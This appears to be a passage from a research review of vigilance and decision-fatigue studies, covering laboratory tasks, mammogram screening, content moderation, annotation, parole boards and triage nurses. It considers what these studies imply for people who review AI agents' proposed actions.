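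Gyles and colleagues think the methods explain part of the disagreement. Anyone who can see the digits 3 and 4 knows that they differ by one, so a mistake is more likely to be a slip or a guess than a misjudgement, and the standard calculation of discrimination doesn't fit slips and guesses. Other experiments described as cognitive may have tested eyesight instead. In one, people watched for lowercase letters among capitals, and the decline was worst when the target was crowded by other letters or appeared at the edge of vision.

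Their own experiment tried to avoid both problems. They told participants to imagine monitoring a computer network for malicious activity. Every 1.5 seconds, four three-digit numbers appeared, and participants pressed a key if the numbers as a group looked malicious, meaning they tended to be above 500. The numbers were easy to read, but the two categories overlapped, so the judgement was uncertain. One display in five was malicious.

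The performance of the 180 participants in the analysis hardly changed over the 12 minutes. Their detection rate, about 76%, was one percentage point lower in the last four minutes than in the first four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The false alarm rate was about 30%, high enough to avoid the problem that Thomson and colleagues identified. Participants' attention lapsed an estimated 7% of the time by the end, up from 5%, but when they were paying attention they judged the numbers a little more accurately than at the start. Their criterion didn't change, and Gyles and colleagues suggest that this was because the instructions gave people a cut-off of 500, which they could remember.

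The study may slightly understate any decline in performance. The researchers excluded 20 of the original 200 participants for scoring below a minimum level of discrimination in at least one of the three four-minute blocks. They set this rule in advance to remove people who hadn't understood the task, but it would also remove someone who started well and then gave up.

Differences in how often targets appeared may explain some of the gap between these studies. Targets made up 20% of the displays in the network task, at most 10% in the experiments by Warm and colleagues, and at most 2% in the one by Claypoole and colleagues, which found the largest decline. The tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure. If rarer targets do lead to larger declines, people reviewing AI agents that seldom propose anything dangerous may get worse by more than the small decline in the network task suggests.

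People in the word experiment by Thomson and colleagues also had to know what each word meant, and their criterion rose. A clear written rule might prevent such a rise, as the cut-off of 500 perhaps did. For example, "Reject anything that deletes files outside this folder" gives reviewers a clear rule, while "Reject anything that looks risky" leaves them to set their own cut-off, which can drift.

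### How reviewing AI proposals differs from these tasks

Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where an experimenter makes people watch something they would never choose to watch for so long. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* answers that researchers have found similar declines in realistic studies of automated driving and military surveillance. Soldiers on three hours of simulated sentry duty also became slower to detect targets. Being made to watch is not peculiar to laboratories, but three features of the standard tasks are largely missing from the review of AI proposals:

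- **Proposals stay on screen.** The skip of Mackworth's pointer was over in a moment, and an observer who blinked or glanced away had lost it. Detection improves as signals last longer, up to about four seconds, and Broadbent concluded in 1971 that there was no decline in detection for signals that don't vanish. A proposal waits until the reviewer has finished with it, so a few seconds of inattention need not cost anything. It does disappear once the reviewer clicks "approve", however, and a reviewer who clicks quickly makes the signal brief again.

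- **The reviewer sets the pace.** People do better in vigilance tasks when they control how fast items appear. They do worse when items come at irregular intervals, probably because they can't use the gaps to rest. A reviewer who can pause between proposals should therefore hold up better than an observer tied to a machine. But an observer in the laboratory can't make a two-hour watch end sooner by paying less attention, whereas a developer waiting for an agent to finish can speed things up by approving without reading. The experiments therefore leave out a temptation that many reviewers face all day.

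- **Each proposal needs a decision.** In most vigilance tasks people respond only when they think they have seen a target, and silence counts as "no". A reviewer has to answer every time, which might keep them more involved. The 2026 Santa Barbara experiment comes closest to this arrangement, and there the criterion rose anyway. Having to answer doesn't force anyone to look, either. A lapse in that experiment could show up as a missing response, but in a queue of permission prompts it is more likely to end in a click on "approve", which the system records in the same way as a careful decision.

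## Do radiologists miss more as a reading session goes on?

Reading screening mammograms, the routine breast X-rays given to women without symptoms, is much more like reviewing AI proposals than the task Mackworth gave his observers. The images stay on the screen, the radiologist sets the pace, and every case needs a decision. Fewer than 1% of the women have cancer, and follow-up tests show which ones. In everyday screening, radiologists call back fewer women for further tests as a session goes on but find nearly as many cancers. They often do worse than that when researchers test them on a prepared set of images.

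### Tests on prepared sets of images

In *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy*, Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010) had 40 radiologists and trainees read 60 bone examinations, half of them with a fracture, once before any clinical work and once after a full day of it. The average "area under the curve" fell from 0.885 to 0.852. This measure is the chance that a reader finds a random case with a fracture more suspicious than a random case without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on how much evidence a reader wants before reporting a fracture, so the fall suggests that tired readers got worse at telling which cases had fractures, and didn't just become more reluctant to report them.

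The readers' eyes also focused less accurately after work. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* describes an eye-tracking study on some of the same images, in which readers took longer late in the day to look directly at a fracture, whether or not they reported it.

Later tests gave mixed results. In *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?* (Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, 2012), 44 readers looked for small lumps in the lungs on CT scans, and their accuracy was again lower after work. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) reports that only the trainees became less accurate, dropping from 79% to 75%. It also describes a test in which radiologists who had worked for eight hours detected major fractures as well as rested colleagues did. *Effect of fatigue on reading computed tomography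 examination* (Krupinski, Schartz and colleagues, 2017) found that, among patients with several injuries, rested readers spent more time on cases with more injuries, but tired readers did not.

These experiments look at hours on shift rather than time on task, as do two studies of everyday work that Taylor-Phillips and Stinton review. In one, ten trainees on shifts of more than ten hours made major errors in about 2% of their reports during the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. In the other, which covered 2.9 million examinations, major errors were more common on longer shifts, under heavier workloads and towards the end of a shift. A long day seems to make radiologists' work worse, at least for some radiologists and some tasks.

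In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) reanalyzed the raw data from six earlier studies, including Krupinski's two workday experiments, to see how performance changed within a session. They combined two of the studies, which left five sets of results. The table gives the change over one session in percentage points. An asterisk marks a change that would be unlikely to arise by chance.

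| Cases in a session | Change in detection rate | Change in false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 mammograms | +15* | −8* |
| 50 mammograms | −7 | −7 |
| 60 bone X-rays | −1 | −27* |
| 100 chest X-rays | −8* | −5 |
| 100 chest CT scans | −41* | −3 |

False alarms fell in all five sets and detections in four, roughly as expected if readers grew more reluctant to report an abnormality. The CT scans don't fit this explanation well, because reluctance that reduced detections that much would normally have reduced false alarms more. By the last 25 scans, readers were giving the lowest possible score to 41% of the scans that contained a lump, up from 10% in the first 25. In many of these scans, they probably never noticed the lump, rather than seeing it and being less confident about it.

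The two mammogram sets showed no such decline, and the readers improved over 27 cases. Session length may explain the difference, but the sets also differed in image type, case difficulty and readers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues chose the six studies because they had the raw data. None of the studies was designed to measure change within a session, and most used only a few different case orders, so harder cases could have come late by chance.

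### Three million readings in Norway

Very few researchers have looked at whether performance declines over time during real work. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in a medical database but knew of only four from real workplaces. Two were about radar, one about airport baggage and one about mammograms.

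The mammogram study, *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021), analysed 2.9 million readings from Norway's national screening programme. The readings were made by 148 radiologists and covered 610,104 women examined between 2012 and 2018. Two radiologists read each examination independently. A batch ended when a radiologist went at least 15 minutes without entering a score.

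Readers found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings among the first three cases of a batch and 3.8 per 1,000 after the 66th, but the order in which cases were read may explain the drop. In batches of a single case, the figure was 47.7 per 1,000. Backmann and colleagues believe that radiographers or the first reader sometimes pointed out a suspicious case, which the radiologist then read before the others, leaving fewer cancers to find later. The same thing could happen in a queue of AI proposals. If reviewers dealt with the alarming ones first, they would catch fewer faults as the day went on simply because fewer were left.

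Backmann and colleagues therefore left out the first three positions and adjusted for time of day, weekday and differences between radiologists. The remaining changes were much smaller. The last two columns below show discrimination (d′) and the criterion (c), calculated from their estimates with the standard formulas.

| Position in batch | Cancers found per 1,000 readings | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
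|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 60 | 3.9 | 87.7% | 4.8% | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| 150 | 3.7 | 85.9% | 4.1% | 2.82 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 3.4 | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

As a session went on, Norwegian radiologists seem to have remained about as good at telling cancers from healthy tissue but to have wanted more evidence before raising a suspicion. Their discrimination hardly changed, even after 300 cases, while their criterion more than doubled. Per 1,000 readings, they found 0.3 fewer cancers and raised about 11 fewer false alarms at position 150 in a session than at position 10. A false alarm meant at least a discussion between radiologists, and only some of these women had to come back for tests.

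The order in which people read the cases could still explain some of the remaining decline. The detection rates are too high because they leave out cancers that both radiologists missed. The median time per case also fell, from 35 seconds at position 10 to 23 seconds at position 150. Backmann and colleagues estimated that faster reading explained 17% of the link between position and cancers found, so most of the decline had some other cause.

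### Reading the same mammograms in opposite orders

England also has two people read each mammogram, which gave researchers a way to test whether tiredness mattered and to reduce its effects at the same time. Readers who go through a batch in the same order both reach the last images when they are least alert, but if one of them starts at the end, someone reasonably fresh looks at every woman's images.

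Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) had already found some sign of a change within sessions in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, which used four years of records from seven readers at one centre. Readers recalled more women among the first ten cases after a break of over an hour than among the next ten. The sample was too small to show whether they also found more cancers in the first ten.

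*Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014) set out the plan for a full trial. When someone opened a batch, the software randomly chose one of four arrangements: both readers forwards, both backwards, or either reader forwards and the other backwards. Because some pairs both read backwards, a reader working backwards couldn't tell whether the other reader was too.

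*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reported the result for 1,194,147 women at 46 centres. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The researchers had hoped for one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 points, which is above this range, so a benefit of that size is unlikely. The two readers also disagreed no more often when they worked in opposite orders (3.43% of cases, against 3.48% in the same order), although the change was meant to help by increasing disagreement.

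There was no benefit even at the 16 centres that concealed the first reader's decision from the second reader. At 30 other centres, the second reader could easily see that decision, which might have hidden a benefit. There was also no benefit among the first and last five cases of each batch, where a difference in alertness should have been greatest.

The trial tested a remedy, so its null result alone doesn't prove that readers stay equally alert. Individual decisions are more direct evidence. Over 40 cases, the first reader's chance of finding a cancer barely changed, while the share of women the reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had not expected this, and they had to explain why such a large change in each reader didn't show up in the results when two readers worked in opposite orders. One possibility is that readers find different things suspicious,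 so the extra women one reader recalls early in a batch aren't the ones the other would recall.

A typical batch contained only 35 women, and reading 40 cases takes about 20 to 30 minutes. Many readers did several batches in a row, so a case's position in its batch could greatly understate how long the reader had been working.

### What happened over 200 mammograms?

The 2024 analysis joined those batches together. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the time of every decision to work out how many mammograms each of the 360 readers had examined since their last break, defined as at least 20 minutes without a decision. The data covered 1,069,566 women. Screening found cancer in 8,761 of them, and another 2,046 developed symptoms of cancer within three years. Including this second group partly fixes the problem in the Norwegian data, which did not count cancers that both readers missed. Some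 of the later cancers will have grown after the screening, though, so not all were misses.

The researchers found no statistically significant fall in cancers detected over 200 mammograms. Everything else they tracked changed:

| Mammograms since the last break | Women recalled | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

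In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest recall rates would mean 28,400 extra recalls a year. Nearly all of them would be false alarms if the number of cancers found really stays the same.

In the English data, the odds of finding a cancer were multiplied by an estimated 0.998 for every five further mammograms (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over a session of 200 mammograms, which contains 40 such steps, the odds would fall by about 8%, with an interval from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 3%. These data rule out a collapse in detection but not a small decline. In Norway, the number of cancers found per 1,000 readings fell by 10% between positions 10 and 200. The two studies' estimates are very similar, although the studies have a reputation for disagreeing about whether detection falls.

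The falls in recall and reading time are much more certain. Half of the readers read each batch in reverse order, and both measures fell through a session in either direction. If the pattern had come from differences between the women at the start and end of a batch, as might happen if a clinic booked older women in the morning, recall should have risen for the people reading in reverse.

Another worry was that fast readers who recall few women might do the longest sessions and so make up most of the late positions. The same problem makes Anthropic's figures for dangerous commands hard to interpret. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues could check for it by looking only at sessions that reached a given length, so that the same readers contributed to the early and late positions. Recall and reading time still fell as these sessions went on.

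Breaks partly reversed the changes. Readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a session after at least eight hours away from reading, and 4.7% when any pause of 20 minutes or more counted as a break. Reading times were also longest at the start of the day, and a short break restored only part of the extra time. In this job, one visible effect of a break is that readers raise more false alarms again. If breaks also help them find cancers, the effect is too small to see in these data.

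The readers chose their own breaks, which could bias the results in a way that no analysis of the same records can correct. Someone who feels their attention slipping may stop after 60 cases, while someone who feels fine carries on to 200. The late cases would then come mostly from people who were still reading well. Comparing sessions of the same length doesn't solve this, because everyone in a long session had decided to keep going. The results apply to experts who can stop when they like, but may not apply to a reviewer who has to clear a queue before going home.

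### Searching less and wanting more evidence

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain the pattern with a model that the psychologist Wolfe and colleagues developed for searches in which targets are rare. In this model, a reader first takes in the whole image at a glance, then picks a suspicious-looking area and judges it. If the evidence is strong enough, the reader recalls the woman. Otherwise the reader moves on to another area, and stops when further searching no longer seems worthwhile.

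In this model, readers who haven't lost any ability can still give up the search sooner, which shortens reading times, and demand more evidence before recalling someone, which reduces recalls. The researchers propose that both changes happen during a session. Their signal detection results are consistent with this, since the criterion rose with no corresponding change in d′.

But readers who become stricter about flagging cases normally miss more cancers too. In sessions that followed a break of at least eight hours, the false-alarm rate fell from 4.7% in the first 30 cases to 3.5% after the 90th. If a reader catches 80% of cancers at the start, the stricter criterion would reduce that to about 76%, assuming that discrimination stays the same and that the bell curves for cancers and normal cases are equally wide. A loss of this size would be well within the uncertainty of the English results.

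The real loss may be smaller. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English readers begin by recalling many women with only minimal signs, almost all of whom are healthy, so becoming a little stricter misses few extra cancers. Experts can also learn a lot from a first glance, sometimes within a quarter of a second, which may guide them to the areas that matter most. A shorter search would then mostly skip areas with little to find. The researchers think Norwegian readers had less time to spare because they were already reading faster, but the two countries also screen different populations at different intervals.

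Reviewers of AI proposals might also become stricter about what they flag, with worse results. A mammogram reader who starts out catching most cancers and raising many false alarms can become somewhat less cautious and still catch many cancers. Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so they had little caution to lose.

### Why do tests and practice disagree?

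The test sets contained far more abnormal cases than real screening does, between 41% and 76% in the 2014 reanalysis. This makes the disagreement more puzzling, because theories of vigilance predict that radiologists' performance would decline more steeply in practice, where abnormal cases are rare, than in the tests.

Control over the pace may partly explain how much performance falls. The largest fall in any of the test sets, 41 points, came from CT scans that played at a preset speed, so readers could miss a lump as it went by, much as Mackworth's subjects could miss a skip of the pointer. Krupinski and colleagues suggested in 2012 that working actively with the display might reduce the effects of fatigue. Airport baggage screening provides some support. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe 22 screeners who controlled the timing of their images and showed little decline when the workload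 was low or moderate. They did decline when it was high, so control over timing may not help much when a queue is building up.

Motivation probably matters too. No patient suffers if a radiologist misses a fracture in an experiment, and earlier research found that the same people can perform quite differently in tests and in the clinic. Screening readers are also specialists who examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, whereas several of the tests included trainees.

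Some of the disagreement may come from small samples. By the reanalysis's count, each test set had between 8 and 22 readers, so only large changes could be distinguished from chance. A study of that size could not have detected the decline in Norway, which was less than one percentage point between the 10th and the 60th case. For a similar reason, if an organisation tests a few of its reviewers on a few dozen planted faults and finds no decline, that is weak evidence that there is none.

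The screening data are a better guide than the tests to how reviewers of AI proposals will behave when those reviewers are experts, work at their own pace and can stop. The tests may be the better guide when the software sets the pace or reviewers have little at stake.

### Tired eyes and steady accuracy

Readers can show signs of fatigue without any measurable loss of accuracy. Chen, Sudin and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)*, used cameras to track the eyes of readers working through 40 cases of tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that shows the breast in many thin slices. Tomosynthesis takes about twice as long to read as an ordinary mammogram, and readers took nearly two hours on average to finish the set.

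Among the 23 readers with usable recordings, blinks lasted an average of about 49 milliseconds during the first case. The average increased by 0.38 milliseconds with each additional case, for a total increase of about 15 milliseconds by the end. Studies of drivers have linked longer blinks to tiredness and worse driving, but the readers' accuracy did not change significantly.

Accuracy may still have changed during the session. The confidence interval is consistent with a reader who started at 85% finishing anywhere between about 77% and 95% after 40 cases. The readers also had unplanned breaks, because the eye tracker filled its storage roughly every 40 minutes and copying the files took a median of six minutes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these pauses may have reduced fatigue. Almost half of the cases contained cancer, so the session had little of the monotony of real screening.

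Longer blinks or feeling tired may therefore be a reason for a reviewer to take a break, but they can't replace measuring how many faults the reviewer catches. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton complain that fatigue research across radiology has many ways to measure tiredness, but hardly anyone has shown which of them predict errors.

### When AI assists the reader

AI could make a reading session easier or harder. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton expected that if AI removed the obviously normal cases, the remaining cases would be more difficult and perhaps more tiring. But a larger share of the remaining cases would be abnormal, which should help readers notice the abnormal ones. AI that marks suspicious areas on every image might instead interrupt readers with false alarms.

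It isn't clear that AI reduces radiologists' workload. *Radiologist burnout* cites a review of 48 studies of AI in medical imaging. Most of the studies reported benefits, but three meta-analyses covering 12 of them found no significant effect. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women. They judged the images more accurately with AI support, but there was no evidence that they read them faster or slower.

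In *AI-assisted radiologists vs. standard double reading for rib fracture detection*, pairs of radiologists were least accurate in the early morning, when they had the most fractures to assess, and their accuracy declined gradually through the afternoon. The AI's accuracy stayed the same all day. This is a good reason to have the AI read every scan, but it doesn't show that a tired radiologist working with the AI will be equally consistent.

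The reader still has to notice when the AI is wrong, and having its answer can make that harder. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a test with 60 mammograms, including 14 where the AI had missed something. In those 14 cases, radiologists working without AI had a detection rate 32% higher than those using it. If readers also search less as a session goes on, a negative AI result could make them stop sooner. The harm from wrong AI answers could then grow with time on task, though this is a prediction from the search model and the test did not measure it.

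Hospitals may already have the data to check whether this happens. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) uses records from 148 radiologists who received AI alerts about possible blood clots in the lungs. The software logged whether they moved the pointer over the AI's prediction to view it, and for how long. The study compares radiologists' agreement with the AI across shifts and times of day. Sorting the same records by the number of scans since the last break would show whether radiologists view the AI's predictions less often and overrule them less as a session goes on.

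## Does judgement worsen after many decisions in content moderation, medicine and courts?

Researchers can show that the decisions of content moderators, judges and most clinicians change over a day much more easily than they can show that those decisions get worse, because they can rarely tell from the records which decisions were wrong. Radiology is an exception, since researchers can eventually count the cancers that radiologists missed. If a judge grants parole less often just before lunch, for example, the judge may be too harsh then or may have been too lenient earlier in the morning.

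### Content moderators have quotas, but no published error rates

Content moderators review large numbers of flagged posts. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025), in *To let content be or not be*, interviewed 16 moderators in India. According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), these moderators routinely received about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 19 seconds per item without breaks. The Intercept (2020) reported that Accenture, which supplied moderators to Facebook, was raising some teams' required reviewing time from 5.5 to 6.3 hours a day. Reviewing 1,500 items in 6.3 hours would leave 15 seconds for each.

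Employers also expect moderators to be at least 95% accurate. The Psychologist's *Invisible workers, hidden dangers* explains that "accurate" here means agreeing with a manager or quality assessor, so a moderator who makes the same mistake as the assessor is scored as correct. Nobody seems to have published moderators' error rates for the first and eighth hours of a shift. *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025), by the researchers who ran the Indian study, says there is little data on whether working conditions affect moderators' decisions. Companies already audit moderators regularly, so they could probably find out whether errors increase during a shift by sorting old audits by hour.

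The interviews do suggest that hurried reviewers drift towards whichever option takes the least work. Chatterjee watched moderators through screen-sharing and saw them pick the items they could assess quickly, which left the complex ones waiting. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. The easiest option there was to remove the post, but for an AI agent's permission prompt it is usually "approve".

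Much of the other research on moderators is about how distressing material affects their health. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, studied an international sample of 166 moderators and a smaller American sample. Zevo Health (2026), summarising what appears to be the same research, reports that hours spent on distressing material did not reliably predict moderators' mental health. By contrast, the survey *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* found more psychological distress among moderators who saw such material more often. Neither result shows whether moderators make more mistakes, because they may decide correctly despite distress, or click without reading even when they feel fine.

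Softening offensive material doesn't necessarily make moderation less tiring. *HateBuffer* (2025) describes a tool that softens hateful text before a moderator reads it. People took longer to review the softened text, and their measured fatigue did not change. The paper also cites evidence that commercial moderators often prefer a few severe cases to many mildly offensive ones, which take more time and mental effort.

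Repetition can distort moderators' judgement even when they aren't tired. TaskUs' *The Hidden Impact of Misinformation on Moderators*, an employer's summary of its own research, reports that professional moderators rated claims as more accurate when they had seen them before. Prompting them to think about accuracy reduced this bias. A moderator could show the bias at the start of a shift if they had seen the claim the day before.

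### People who label or judge text in long runs

Better records exist for data annotators, who label text and images for researchers and AI companies. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed nine million annotations by crowd workers, who do small tasks online for pay. In the task most like reviewing AI proposals, workers saw an image with a question and answer written by someone else, and voted on whether the pair was correct. Each task contained 50 pairs and took about three minutes. Among the 177 people who did at least 100 of these tasks, average agreement with the majority vote was 88.1% at the start and 89.0% at the end.

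This is good evidence that the workers' scores did not decline over weeks, but weaker evidence that they did not decline within a single sitting. Hata and colleagues measured time as a share of each person's total time on the job, so a decline that began each afternoon and was gone by morning would average out. The workers could also stop whenever they liked, and all had a 95% approval rating before they began.

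The measure is also weak because workers could score well without reading the pairs. Majorities judged about 88% of the question-and-answer pairs by long-term writers to be correct. If that was typical of the pairs people voted on, someone who approved every pair unread would have agreed with the majority about 88% of the time, much as these workers did. The workers may well have read everything, but a steady overall score can't show that. The detection rate for wrong pairs could, but the results don't include it.

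*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes three students who labelled the tone of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, in seven batches between March and May. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Two of the three also gave the same label in longer and longer runs, which may mean they had begun labelling with little thought.

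Working faster does not seem to have caused the decline. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off. The time between their labels for the same tweet was a better predictor. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that coursework and tests forced the students to spread out their work in later batches. Agreement of 0.98 is surprisingly high for tweets whose tone was often ambiguous. The students were supposed to work independently, but if they sometimes sat together and compared notes, the early agreement was inflated and the real decline was smaller than the one measured.

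A more direct way to check whether people's standards have moved is to show them the same item twice without telling them. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged passages from research papers, with "annoying" as one of the labels. Each saw 80 hidden repeats, and they gave the same label as before to 61 and 67 of them. One annotator used "annoying" at a steady rate after the first fifth of the work. The other used it more in the second of two batches labelled on different days, for 10.0% of the recent papers, up from 5.6%, but at a steady rate within each batch. Someone who saw only the overall rise could easily have mistaken it for fatigue.

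Experienced people may be able to speed up without becoming less accurate. In *Social Turing Tests* (2012), experts and crowd workers judged whether social media profiles were fake, and both groups spent less time on later profiles. The experts stayed as accurate, while the crowd workers tended to get worse. Specialist mammogram readers also sped up without any clear loss of detection.

Judging news is harder, and the evidence of a decline is less clear. *FakeNewsLab* (2021) found only a slight fall in accuracy from the first question to the last, too small to count as evident fatigue. *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports a larger drop. Participants judged whether fragments of news were real or fake and whether a person or a machine had written them. Their accuracy at detecting fake news fell from 71.2% over the first ten items to 60.9% over items 21 to 30.

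Loth and colleagues call this result descriptive and exploratory. They pooled answers from everyone who reached a given position, and leave it to later work to account for dropout and for differences between participants. Dropout must have been high, because the 504 participants made only 2,438 judgements, fewer than five each on average. At most 96 of them can have reached item 21, and only if everyone else stopped after one item. The early figure therefore comes from far more people than the late one, and the few who continued may have been less accurate from the start.

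Participants' accuracy at spotting machine-written text stayed at about 56%. Loth and colleagues take this as a sign that fatigue affects some judgements and not others, but guessing would produce 50%, so accuracy could fall only about six points before reaching chance.

### The parole judges

Psychologists and economists who study runs of decisions use the term "decision fatigue", which *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) defines as a gradual shift towards decisions that take less mental effort. The best-known evidence comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a study of 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges on two parole boards. Most rulings were on requests for parole, and the rest were on requests to change its terms or the prisoner's conditions. The judges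 heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and two meal breaks divided the day into three sessions. They ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session. The share fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break.

Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated rulings wear judges down until they default to the easier decision of leaving the prisoner where he is. Favourable rulings took longer than unfavourable ones (7.4 minutes against 5.2) and had longer written verdicts. The number of cases since the last break also predicted rulings better than the number of minutes did. This hints that making decisions matters more than the passage of time, but the two rose together so closely that their effects are hard to separate.

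Critics replied that neither the order of the cases nor the timing of the breaks was random. According to the summary in Glöckner (2016), *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and learned that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session. Such prisoners are less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained when they adjusted for whether prisoners had a lawyer, but they did not report whether it was as large as before the adjustment.

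Glöckner's own objection is that differences in case length could produce the decline without fatigue. He simulated a judge who never tires, decides every case on its merits and avoids starting a case that would run past the end of the session, and the resulting decline looked much like the real one. This judge can start almost any case with 15 minutes left, but with five minutes left, only 12% of the cases that would end favourably still fit, compared with 46% of the others. The last cases before a break are therefore mostly refusals, and the long case that the judge put off comes first after the break, which raises the rate of favourable rulings at that point.

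This works only if someone can guess roughly how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew nothing about a case until the prisoner appeared, but Glöckner thinks the size of the file or the presence of a lawyer could be enough of a clue. Without such a guess, his simulation produced a drop of only about 15%, and only when he left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done for their graph, and made each ruling slightly similar to the previous one.

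New data from the same parole system show a smaller decline. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the original study, analysed 804 rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008 without cutting off the ends of sessions. The share of prisoners granted parole fell from about 60% to about 30%. The decline persisted among prisoners with lawyers and among those without, and there was little sign that judges planned around the length of a session.

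A real effect of position now seems more likely than not, but the famous fall to nearly zero was probably exaggerated. Sources still disagree about how the cases were ordered. The 2011 paper says that the order depended on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, the 2025 paper cites officials who say that the prison service set it at random, and the critics' interviewees said it wasn't random. Mental depletion is also a doubtful explanation for a large effect. Glöckner notes that when 23 laboratories tested it on 2,142 people, they found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be zero. The pattern also isn't the same in all courts. Meier and colleagues mention a study in which asylum judges were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants.

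Meier and colleagues provide some evidence on whether the late rulings were worse. They used the order of cases as a natural experiment to study prisoners who got parole because they appeared early. Each extra percentage point in the chance of parole reduced the chance of a later return to prison by 0.6 points. If the order really was arbitrary, the extra refusals late in a session did not prevent reoffending, and may have increased it.

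### Prescriptions and triage calls

Doctors' decisions also change during the day. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* describes two well-known studies. In one, Linder and colleagues found that primary care doctors prescribed more antibiotics as a shift went on. In the other, Philpot and colleagues found that patients with back pain were more likely to get opioids by the end of the day. Researchers have interpreted both patterns as fatigue, because writing a prescription is quicker than explaining to a patient why they don't need one. But patients who come late in the day may differ from those who come in the morning, which could also explain the patterns.

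*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) compared tired and fresh staff dealing with the same patients, using 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care. Nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of callers at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. Different people call at night, and other clinics are closed, so the rise may not be due to tired nurses becoming more cautious.

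In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of a morning shift work alongside nurses who have just started, and the system assigns callers to them more or less at random. Andersson and colleagues compared the two groups. The morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and handled about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for 36 minutes and handled about four. The study also compared calls just before and just after breaks of 8 to 40 minutes. The researchers predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings and would more often choose the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint. They fixed both predictions and the analysis before they had access to the data.

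| Comparison | Change in urgency rating (scale of 0 to 4) | Odds of choosing the nurse's usual rating |
|---|---|---|
| End of morning shift, against start of afternoon shift | +0.07 (0.00 to 0.14) | × 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) |
| Before a break, against after it | −0.06 (−0.15 to 0.03) | × 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) |

The brackets give 95% credible intervals, which probably contain the true values. Andersson and colleagues conclude that the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the effect they predicted. This ratio overstates the case against decision fatigue. They assumed in their statistical model that changes of ten points were plausible, on a scale with only five values, and under that assumption almost any small effect counts as evidence of no effect. If one expects changes of around 0.2 points instead, the urgency ratings in the shift comparison hardly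 favour either hypothesis.

The intervals are more informative. They rule out effects anywhere near as large as those in the most striking earlier studies, but not a slight rise in urgency ratings at the end of a shift. In one of those earlier studies, led by Persson, the share of orthopaedic patients scheduled for surgery fell from about 40% to 20% over half a day.

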